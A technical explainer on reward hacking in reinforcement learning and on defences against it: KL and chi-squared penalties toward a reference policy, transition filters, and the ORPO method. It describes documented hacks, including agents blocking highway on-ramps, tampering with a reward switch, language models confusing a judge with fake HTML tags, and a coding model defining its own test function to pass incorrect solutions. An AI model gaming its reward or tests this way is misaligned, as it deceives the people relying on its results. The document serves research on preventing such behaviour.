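# Preventing Reward Hacking Without Blocking Improvement: Policy Constraints and Transition Filters

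## How agents exploit a misspecified reward

In reward hacking, a reinforcement learning agent earns more reward while doing worse at the task its designers intended. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to stack blocks. If its reward depends on the height of a block's bottom face, the agent may learn to flip the block over instead of stacking it.

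An agent can exploit a misspecified reward because it trains on a proxy reward that only partly matches the intended reward. The intended reward expresses what the designer wants, and the agent never observes it. Designers can rarely make the two match completely. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort, compliance with traffic law and other goals. Many of these are hard to measure, and someone would have to weigh them against each other.

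Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train on an imperfect proxy and still get good behaviour. One family of defences keeps the trained policy close to a reference policy that the designer already trusts. Another screens the agent's experience as it arrives and discards whatever would teach the agent a hack. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), the method of Opryshko and colleagues, takes this second approach. In either family, a rule strict enough to block hacks may also block useful learning.

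### States, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step, the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. Each such step is called a transition. The agent's policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. A policy is deterministic if it always chooses the same action in a given state, and stochastic otherwise.

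Rewards add up to a return, in which later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the expected return of a policy under a reward function $R$ is

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Opryshko and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.95 in their gridworlds, small simulated environments made of square cells. With this discount factor, a reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Let $R$ be the proxy reward and $R^*$ the intended reward. Training increases $J_R$, but the designer cares about $J_{R^*}$.

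Many agents learn a value function, $Q(s,a)$, instead of searching over policies directly. $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. An agent with an accurate value function only has to pick the action with the highest value. After each transition, the learning rule moves $Q(s,a)$ a little towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the policy would take next. A large reward in one state therefore raises the values of the states that lead to it.

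An off-policy learner can improve one policy with transitions from a different policy, typically an older version of the same agent. It stores transitions in a replay buffer and draws a random batch for every update, so a single transition may shape the value function many times. A misleading transition keeps doing damage as long as it stays in the buffer. This explains the appeal of a transition filter, a rule that decides whether a new transition may enter the buffer.

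The last concept is the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big].$$

Suppose an agent alternates for ever between two cells. With $\gamma$ = 0.95 the starting cell has a share of 1/1.95, or about 0.51, and the other cell has the remaining 0.49. The shares sum to one, and the return follows from them directly:

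$$J_R(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Return is a sum of rewards weighted by the occupancy measure. (Laidlaw and colleagues scale their returns to remove the factor in front.) This linearity is why safe proxies are so rare.

### Three routes to a hack

Some proxies omit something that matters. Laidlaw and colleagues study a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate a larger population of human drivers. The intended reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, but a policy that maximises average speed uses the autonomous cars to block the highway on-ramps. Highway traffic then moves freely, which raises the average, while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The proxy doesn't measure how long they wait, because a stationary car contributes a speed of zero however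 long it has stood there.

An agent can also tamper with the channel that delivers the reward. In the gridworld Rocks and Diamonds, one of the test environments of Opryshko and colleagues, a diamond in the goal area yields +1 per step and a rock yields −1. A switch in the grid changes the reward the agent observes for a rock to +10, though the designer still prefers diamonds. The original reward had the right sign for both objects, but the agent gains by altering the reward it observes.

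A third way to exploit a misspecified reward is to distort the observations it depends on. In Tomato Watering, the agent has to keep tomatoes watered as they dry out at random. The grid contains a bucket that makes every cell appear to hold a watered tomato. The intended reward counts only the tomatoes that really have water, but the agent collects a high reward for tomatoes that only appear watered.

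These routes overlap. Skalse, Howe and colleagues note in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering, provided the state records the tampering's effects. On that view, tampering is another case of a reward that omits something. Formally, all three routes involve a proxy that departs from the intended reward at some state-action pairs. They differ in practice because somebody who can see the real state of the world can spot a blocked on-ramp or a flipped switch, but a safeguard that relies on the agent's own observations cannot detect what the bucket hides.

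### Box Moving

Opryshko and colleagues designed a still simpler gridworld, Box Moving, to show what a defence should accept and what it should reject. The agent moves up or down a corridor. Some cells carry arrows, and stepping on one moves a box in the arrow's direction. The designer wants the box to go up. When it reaches the top, it jumps back to the centre so the agent can move it up again. In their diagram, the ordinary rewards are +1 and −1. The environment has three versions, which differ in an extra reward of +5.

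| Version | Where the +5 lies | What collecting it does to the box |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nowhere | Nothing to collect |
| Full | On a bottom cell | The agent keeps stepping on down-arrows, and the box moves down |
| No-Hack | On the top cell | It does not get in the way of moving the box up |

In the Safe version, an agent can only earn reward by doing the task, so this version provides experience free of hacking. Opryshko and colleagues explain on their project page that the +5 in the Full version comes from a fault in the reward system. An agent that pressed the cell on every second step would collect a discounted proxy return of 5/(1 − 0.95²), or about 51, from that cell alone. The agent can still raise its return without hacking by alternating between two up-arrows.

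The No-Hack version is the control. An agent trained in the Safe version has never received a reward of +5, so the reward is equally unfamiliar in No-Hack and Full, but collecting it is acceptable in No-Hack. A defence that rejected every unfamiliar reward would work in Full but wrongly reject the +5 in No-Hack, and testing only in Full would not reveal this mistake.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

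Researchers broadly agree that hacking means gaining proxy reward and losing intended reward. They differ over the baseline from which to measure the loss.

For Laidlaw and colleagues the baseline is the reference policy. Their definition starts by asking what makes a reward function a proxy in the first place. Optimising the exact reverse of the intended reward would also end badly, yet it would be odd to call this hacking, because nobody would have taken that reward for a reasonable proxy. They therefore require the two rewards to correlate over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits:

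$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{R-\bar{R}}{\sigma_{R}}\cdot\frac{R^*-\bar{R}^*}{\sigma_{R^*}}\right] = r > 0,$$

where the bars and the sigmas denote the means and standard deviations of the two rewards over those same pairs. Given such a proxy, hacking occurs when a policy optimised for it earns less intended return than the reference policy:

$$J_{R^*}(\pi) < J_{R^*}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

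The correlation requirement constrains the proxy very little in states that the reference policy rarely or never reaches. For example, average speed qualifies as a proxy because it correlates with commute times under human driving, but human drivers almost never stop permanently on an on-ramp, so that state has little effect on the correlation.

Opryshko and colleagues use no reference policy. They look at a single update, from a policy $\pi$ to a policy $\pi'$, and say that it induces reward hacking if

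$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi).$$

The baseline is then the agent's policy before the update. An example with invented returns shows how much the two definitions can differ. Suppose the reference policy has an intended return of 10 and the proxy return rises in both of the following cases.

| Intended return before the update | Intended return after the update | Hacking by the reference baseline? | Hacking by the update baseline? |
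|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | No, 12 is above 10 | Yes, 12 is below 14 |
| 6 | 8 | Yes, 8 is below 10 | No, 8 is above 6 |

An agent whose true reward rises to 14 and then falls to 12 has hacked only under the definition of Opryshko and colleagues. An agent whose true reward recovers from 6 to 8 is still in a hacked state under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, although its last update was an improvement.

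Comparing an agent with the reference policy helps the designer decide whether to use it, since the designer may be better off without a system that does worse than the reference. This baseline also avoids treating every mediocre result as a hack. However, whether an agent counts as hacking then depends on how good the reference is, so with a poor enough reference, an agent can lose most of what it has learned and never count as hacking. The update baseline catches that loss, and it suits a method that has to judge one transition at a time. But it ignores the level of performance the agent has reached, and it does not count an update that lowers both returns as hacking. A training program cannot test either definition directly, because both depend on the intended return, which the agent cannot observe.

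### Why almost every proxy is hackable

One might hope to avoid the problem by choosing a proxy that is imperfect but harmless. Skalse and colleagues examine when such a proxy exists. They call two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

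A pair of reward functions is unhackable over a set of policies if switching between policies in the set never raises the return under one reward while lowering it under the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic (proxy 1, intended 1) then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (proxy 0, intended 2), so the pair of rewards is hackable. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot must either always or never clean a given room. It becomes hackable if the robot may randomise. Always cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and an intended return of 1, while cleaning the attic nine times out of ten and the kitchen every time has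 a lower proxy return, 0.9, but a higher intended return, 1.9.

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to environments with finitely many states and actions, in which there is more than one action and every state is reachable. It covers stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. A reward function is trivial on a set of policies if they all have the same return under it, and two reward functions are equivalent on the set if they rank its policies in the same order. According to the theorem, if a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the whole set are equivalent on it. "Open" means roughly that any policy's action probabilities can be shifted slightly in every direction without leaving the set. The set of all stationary policies contains an open set, so the theorem applies to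 it. The abstract's looser version, that two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, leaves out the equivalent pairs.

The proof relies on return being linear in a policy's discounted visits to each state-action pair. With these visits as coordinates, each policy is a point, and each reward function has a direction along which return rises fastest. When two reward functions have different directions, some steps raise return under one and lower it under the other, and a set of policies with volume in this space always has room for a small step of that kind. No such step exists only if the directions coincide, which makes the rewards equivalent, or if return under one reward is constant across the set, which makes that reward trivial.

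Considering only good policies does not help. Skalse and colleagues show that the policies within any fixed positive distance of the optimal return still contain an open set, and so do policies that are nearly but not fully deterministic. But for any reward function and any finite set with at least two policies that differ in how often they visit states and actions, there is a second reward function that is non-trivial, not equivalent to the first and yet unhackable with respect to it. This is possible because a finite set leaves out the policies between its members, and every policy change that raises one reward while lowering the other may involve a policy that was left out.

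Skalse and colleagues conclude that anyone who trains on a proxy can therefore either limit the set of possible policies or control the optimisation, for instance by limiting it. One could also stop optimising reward functions and, say, imitate demonstrations. A penalty for departing from a reference policy relies on the first option, since it discourages policies far from the reference, and a transition filter uses the second. Neither fully avoids the problem the theorem identifies. The neighbourhood of a reference policy that gives every action some probability still has volume, so hackable pairs exist inside it too, though staying close to the reference can limit the size of the loss.

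The definition is arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues say. A pair counts as hackable even if the only conflict involves a policy that no training run would find. In their example, a dishwashing agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would rank that outcome badly. An unhackable pair guarantees that no hacking will occur, but a hackable pair may not lead to hacking in practice, and how often it does is an empirical question.

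### Capability and the amount of optimisation

The early systematic evidence comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built four environments with misspecified rewards and varied the agents' capability by changing model size, action resolution, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often achieved higher proxy reward and lower intended reward. In some cases both rewards rose at first, then the intended reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Skalse and colleagues count hacking in five of the nine settings that Pan and colleagues tried.

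Later experiments are more informative about the amount of optimisation than about capability. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on the proxy in three of the same environments, without any restraint. The median intended reward over five runs fell as follows, in each environment's own units.

| Environment | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 |
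| Pandemic mitigation | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72,600 | −599,000 |

These losses are large, but Laidlaw and colleagues chose the environments because they were known cases of reward hacking, so the figures indicate how severe hacking can be but not how often it happens.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) studies training with human feedback, in which a model of human preferences supplies the reward. It finds that once the reward passes a threshold, further gains often lead to hacking and worse answers, and it recommends bounding the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) introduces two environments that induce hacking even in Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Capability seems to make hacks easier to find, but modest agents seem to find them too if the loophole is within reach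 and training continues for long enough.

### Admitting a hack and refusing an improvement

A defence can therefore fail by letting a hack through or by blocking a change that would have helped. Opryshko and colleagues call rejecting harmful changes "safety" and not rejecting beneficial ones "permissiveness". In Box Moving, a defence fails on safety if it allows a press of the +5 cell in the Full version, and on permissiveness if it rejects the +5 in the No-Hack version.

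An agent can avoid every new hack by not learning at all, or accept every improvement by learning from everything. A claim that a method prevents hacking therefore means little unless we also know how much improvement the method blocks. The claim also depends on the baseline. In the invented example, the drop from 14 to 12 is a safety failure if the baseline is the agent's previous policy, but acceptable if it is the reference policy.

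People will often eventually notice a reward hack that gets through, for instance when a queue forms on an on-ramp, but they won't notice a refused improvement, because they never see the policy the agent would have learned. In simulation, experimenters can detect the loss by training a second agent, an Oracle, directly on the intended reward and measuring how far the protected agent falls short of it. Outside simulation there is usually no Oracle, since a designer who could write down the intended reward would not have needed a proxy.

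## Penalising departure from a reference policy

One way to keep an agent close to a reference policy is to train it on the proxy reward and penalise it for moving away. Language model developers have long used a penalty that compares how the two policies choose their actions. Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing the states the policies reach and the actions they take there, and prove a lower bound on intended reward for this penalty.

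### The KL penalty in language-model training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fine-tune a language model on example answers, ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score. The score is the proxy reward, and the fine-tuned model from the first step is usually the reference policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective:

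$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer and $\beta$ is a coefficient that the developer chooses. The KL divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions match, and it grows as $P$ puts more probability on answers that are rare under $Q$. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

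The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much proxy reward the policy must gain to pay for a given departure. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference policy gives a hacked answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer 3 points above all others. The best policy gives the hacked answer 2.7% of the time with $\beta$ = 3, 17% with $\beta$ = 1, and 80% with $\beta$ = 0.5. An excellent answer with the same score and starting probability would rise to the same percentages. An answer that the reference policy never gives stays at zero probability, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, whether it is a hack or an improvement.

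Training programs estimate the penalty from the tokens the model samples, as $\beta$ times the difference between each token's log-probabilities under the trained and reference policies. According to the handbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt, adds it to the loss instead.

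### Over-optimisation and extreme rewards

The classic measurements of how far a language model can move before its proxy misleads it come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the intended reward. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences, then optimised policies against those proxies. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

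$$R_{\mathrm{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The score rises at first, peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$, and then falls. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$, so a policy could move further before the score turned down.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not raise that peak. Changing the penalty's strength changed how far the policy moved but not the gold score at any given distance, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

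They also found that KL divergence is a poor measure of how strongly a policy has been optimised. Sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest score increases KL far less than reinforcement learning does for the same gain. They noted that a small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there is another policy with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

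For example, suppose the chance that an answer from the reference policy has a proxy reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Consider a policy that produces an answer with a proxy reward above one million once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 10, yet its KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, so that the chance was $e^{-t}$, this policy would make the same gain with a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Provided that the intended reward has light tails, it hardly changes in either case, because the policy differs from the reference on so few answers.

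The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Relaxing the KL penalty can raise the intended reward without limit if the intended reward and the error in the reward are independent and light-tailed, and the intended reward has no upper limit. But Kwa and colleagues expect that errors in practice are not independent, and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

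Bounding the reward removes the problem, and changing the penalty may too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can penalise rare events more heavily. It proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a limit on this divergence also limits how much the proxy reward can increase.

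### What recent work finds about KL penalties

Recent experiments suggest that the KL penalty helps most when the reward comes from a fallible judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen 2.5 language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In some runs, a program checked the final answer and its format. In others, a second language model judged the answer after being given the correct solution. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

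| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Program, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

When Ackermann and colleagues used a judge to supply the reward, models learned to confuse it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Without a KL penalty, the larger model almost stopped solving problems; the penalty prevented this collapse. When the program supplied the reward, the same penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger model's.

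The last column gives the results of penalising large policy gradients, which requires no reference policy. The theory is that sharp peaks in the proxy reward are often errors. Periodically resetting the reference to the current policy also helped. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, a summarisation model with 1 billion parameters trained this way beat the reference answers 78% of the time, against 62% with a fixed reference. Some of the performance lost under a KL penalty may therefore come from keeping the reference fixed.

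A KL penalty can block more improvement on tasks with a loophole. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studies a coding model that can cheat by defining its own test function, which passes an incorrect solution. Without a penalty, the model cheated in 49.8% of responses under one of the prompts. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model under every prompt, so the model learned little of what training could have taught it.

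Some developers have dropped the penalty, mainly where a program can check the answer. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large-scale training efforts from 2025 that succeeded without one. The penalty may still protect abilities outside the training task. *APO* (2025), which trains models on images and text, reports that removing the penalty improved reasoning scores but lowered results on general benchmarks.

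Choosing the coefficient is hard because a distance from the reference policy that is safe for one model can be too large for another. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a well-tuned KL penalty kept training under control, but the result was sensitive to the coefficient. In runs that used an entropy bonus instead of a reference policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely over-optimised at KL values that caused no collapse in either a smaller or a larger model.

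*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* raises the more basic objection that an agent under a KL penalty still maximises the wrong reward, only within a smaller region. A guarantee therefore has to relate the size of that region to how wrong the proxy can be within it. The correlation in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy makes this possible.

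### Small changes in action, large changes in state

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *r*-correlated if it meets their definition, where $r$ is its correlation with the intended reward under the reference policy. This correlation gives little information about states the reference policy seldom visits, so a penalty should keep the agent out of them. A penalty that compares action probabilities may fail to do this.

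In a glucose simulator, for example, the agent sets insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The intended reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks close to the reference policy if one compares only the doses. But the shortfalls accumulate, and the patient's typical glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy measures detects the change, because the agent now spends its time in states that the reference policy rarely reaches.

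Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on action distributions from a broad family, which includes KL and chi-squared, can guarantee that a policy with a better penalised score also has a better intended return. Their proof uses an agent that starts in a good state and can take an action that leads permanently to a bad one. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the reference policy takes the harmful action with probability 1% at each step. The agent then spends about 50% of its discounted time in the good state. If a new policy raises the probability to 2%, that share falls to about 34%, although the KL divergence between the two action distributions in the good state is only about 0.004 nats.

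The proxy in this example gives higher reward to the bad state, so the new policy gains proxy reward while losing intended reward. The proxy still counts as *r*-correlated because the two rewards agree in other states, where the agent's actions change nothing. As the discount factor approaches one and the probability of leaving shrinks accordingly, the action penalty tends to zero, but the loss of intended reward does not.

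For a chatbot that answers single prompts, the two kinds of penalty coincide because the prompts come from a fixed dataset and the policy affects only the answers. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the KL versions also agree if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to a given text. They expect the two to diverge as developers train language-model agents over multi-turn conversations or with tools, where the agent's actions affect what it sees next.

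Even for single answers, a training program may not apply the full penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that a penalty added to the loss token by token leaves out the current token's effect on the text that follows. It proposes including the later divergence in each token's penalty.

### Why chi-squared penalises rare states more

The choice of divergence matters as well. Written for occupancy measures, the two candidates are

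$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}\right], \qquad \chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

The KL and chi-squared divergences both depend on the ratio of how often the new policy visits each state-action pair to how often the reference does. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio over the pairs that the new policy visits, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself.

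| How much more often the new policy visits a pair | Contribution to KL per visit | Contribution to chi-squared per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.7 | 1 |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 9 |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 999 |

An agent that finds a hack where the reference policy almost never goes therefore receives a small penalty under KL and a very large one under chi-squared. In the heavy-tailed example above, the rare high-scoring answers produce a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million. Kwa and colleagues point out that their result also applies to KL between occupancy measures, so comparing states instead of actions does not solve the problem by itself.

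The Rényi divergence of order two is the logarithm of one plus chi-squared. A chi-squared penalty can also fail if the reward's tail is heavy enough. If the chance of a reward above $t$ were $1/t^{1.5}$, the variance would be infinite, and the same gain of 10 would have a chi-squared divergence of only about 0.1. Any guarantee based on chi-squared therefore requires the reward to have finite variance under the reference policy.

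### A lower bound on intended reward

Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues combines the correlation and the chi-squared divergence into one bound. Let $\bar J = (1-\gamma)J$ be the return scaled so that it equals the average reward under the occupancy measure, and let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{R^*}$ be the standard deviations of the proxy and intended rewards under the reference policy. For any policy that visits only state-action pairs the reference policy also visits,

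$$\frac{\bar J_{R^*}(\pi)-\bar J_{R^*}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma_{R^*}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\bar J_{R}(\pi)-\bar J_{R}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma_{R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right).$$

The left side is the gain in intended reward, in standard deviations. The right side increases with the gain in proxy reward and decreases with the policy's distance from the reference. The weaker the correlation, the more each unit of distance reduces the right side.

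The proof takes the part of the proxy that the intended reward does not explain and limits how much the policy can gain from it. Let $Z$ and $Z^*$ be the proxy and intended rewards after subtracting their means under the reference policy and dividing by their standard deviations. The unexplained part is $e = Z - rZ^*$. Under the reference policy, its mean is zero and its variance is $1 + r^2 - 2r^2 = 1 - r^2$. Because the mean is zero, the average of $e$ under the new policy depends only on the difference between the two occupancy measures:

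$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[e] = \sum_{s,a}\Big(\sqrt{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\;e\Big)\left(\frac{\mu_\pi-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\sqrt{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}}\right) \le \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

The last step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of products is at most the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. Here the squares of the first factor sum to the variance of $e$, and those of the second sum to the chi-squared divergence. Since $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[e]$ equals the standardised gain in proxy reward minus $r$ times the standardised gain in intended reward, rearranging gives the theorem.

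Suppose the proxy and intended rewards have a correlation of 0.8, and a policy's proxy reward is 1.8 standard deviations above the reference policy's. Suppose also that the chi-squared divergence is 4, as it would be if the policy kept only a fifth of the reference policy's behaviour and left the relative frequencies within that fifth unchanged. The square root of $1 - 0.8^2$ is 0.6, so the distance term is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The guaranteed gain in intended reward is then (1.8 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.75 standard deviations.

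If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 9, the distance term is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the guaranteed improvement falls to zero. The policy is then certain to do at least as well as the reference, but may not do better. At a divergence of 16, the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.75 standard deviations.

For a given chi-squared divergence, a worse proxy lowers the largest gain that the bound can guarantee, despite the factor $1/r$. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, cannot exceed the square root of the divergence, so the bound is at most $(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$ times that square root. This multiplier is 0.5 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 0.1 at 0.2.

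Dropping the terms that do not depend on the policy gives an objective that an agent can train on:

$$\max_\pi\; \bar J_R(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_R\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The reference policy scores the same on this objective as on the proxy alone, since its distance from itself is zero. A policy that maximises the objective scores at least as high, so it cannot have a lower intended return than the reference. The theorem does not guarantee a higher intended return, and in some environments the bound can never rise above zero.

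The designer can measure $\sigma_R$ by running the reference policy, but the correlation $r$ depends on the intended reward. For a learned reward model, Laidlaw and colleagues show that $r$ is at least $1-\epsilon$ if the model's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the variance of the intended reward. A designer who can obtain reliable labels for a sample of that behaviour can therefore bound $r$. A hand-written proxy has no such estimate, so the designer has to guess $r$ or collect labels.

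### How ORPO trains the policy

An agent cannot compute its occupancy measure directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore estimate the ratio between the two occupancy measures with a discriminator, a neural network trained to distinguish the new policy's experience from the reference policy's. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

The discriminator gives each state-action pair a number $\hat d(s,a)$. Training pushes this number up for pairs from the new policy and down for pairs from the reference, by minimising

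$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log(1+e^{-\hat d})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log(1+e^{\hat d})\big].$$

A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For example, if the new policy visits a pair four times as often as the reference, the discriminator should assign an 80% probability to an observation of that pair having come from the new policy, which corresponds to $\hat d = \log 4$. In the glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the discriminator's output with the exact ratio and found a good match.

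Each round of training then has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and the reference policy to collect the same number of trajectories from each.
2. Train the discriminator on the two sets.
3. Estimate the chi-squared divergence as the average of $e^{\hat d} - 1$ over the current policy's experience.
4. Replace each reward in that experience with
$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\widehat{\chi^2}}}\left(e^{\hat d(s,a)}-1\right).$$
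5. Update the policy with PPO on the adjusted rewards, and start again.

Differentiating the penalised objective gives an adjusted reward, which is lower than the proxy reward for state-action pairs that the agent visits more often than the reference policy does, and slightly higher for pairs it visits less often. With $\lambda$ at 0.6 standard deviations of the proxy reward and an estimated divergence of 4, a pair that the agent visits 11 times as often as the reference loses 3 standard deviations of reward, while one that it hardly ever visits gains about 0.3. A KL version of ORPO instead subtracts $\lambda\hat d$ from the proxy reward.

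Estimating the chi-squared divergence involves exponentiating the discriminator's output, so small errors in that output can produce enormous penalties. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore cap the penalty on each step and discard the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating the divergence. Without the cap, training crashed with numerical errors. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed the results little. However, the cap makes the trained objective differ from the one in the theorem, and it limits the penalty where chi-squared would otherwise make it largest.

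### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments with different proxies and reference policies.

| Environment | What is wrong with the proxy | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Imitates a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic mitigation | Omits the political cost of restrictions | Imitates hand-written and real government strategies |
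| Glucose monitoring | Gives priority to the cost of insulin | Imitates a standard insulin controller |
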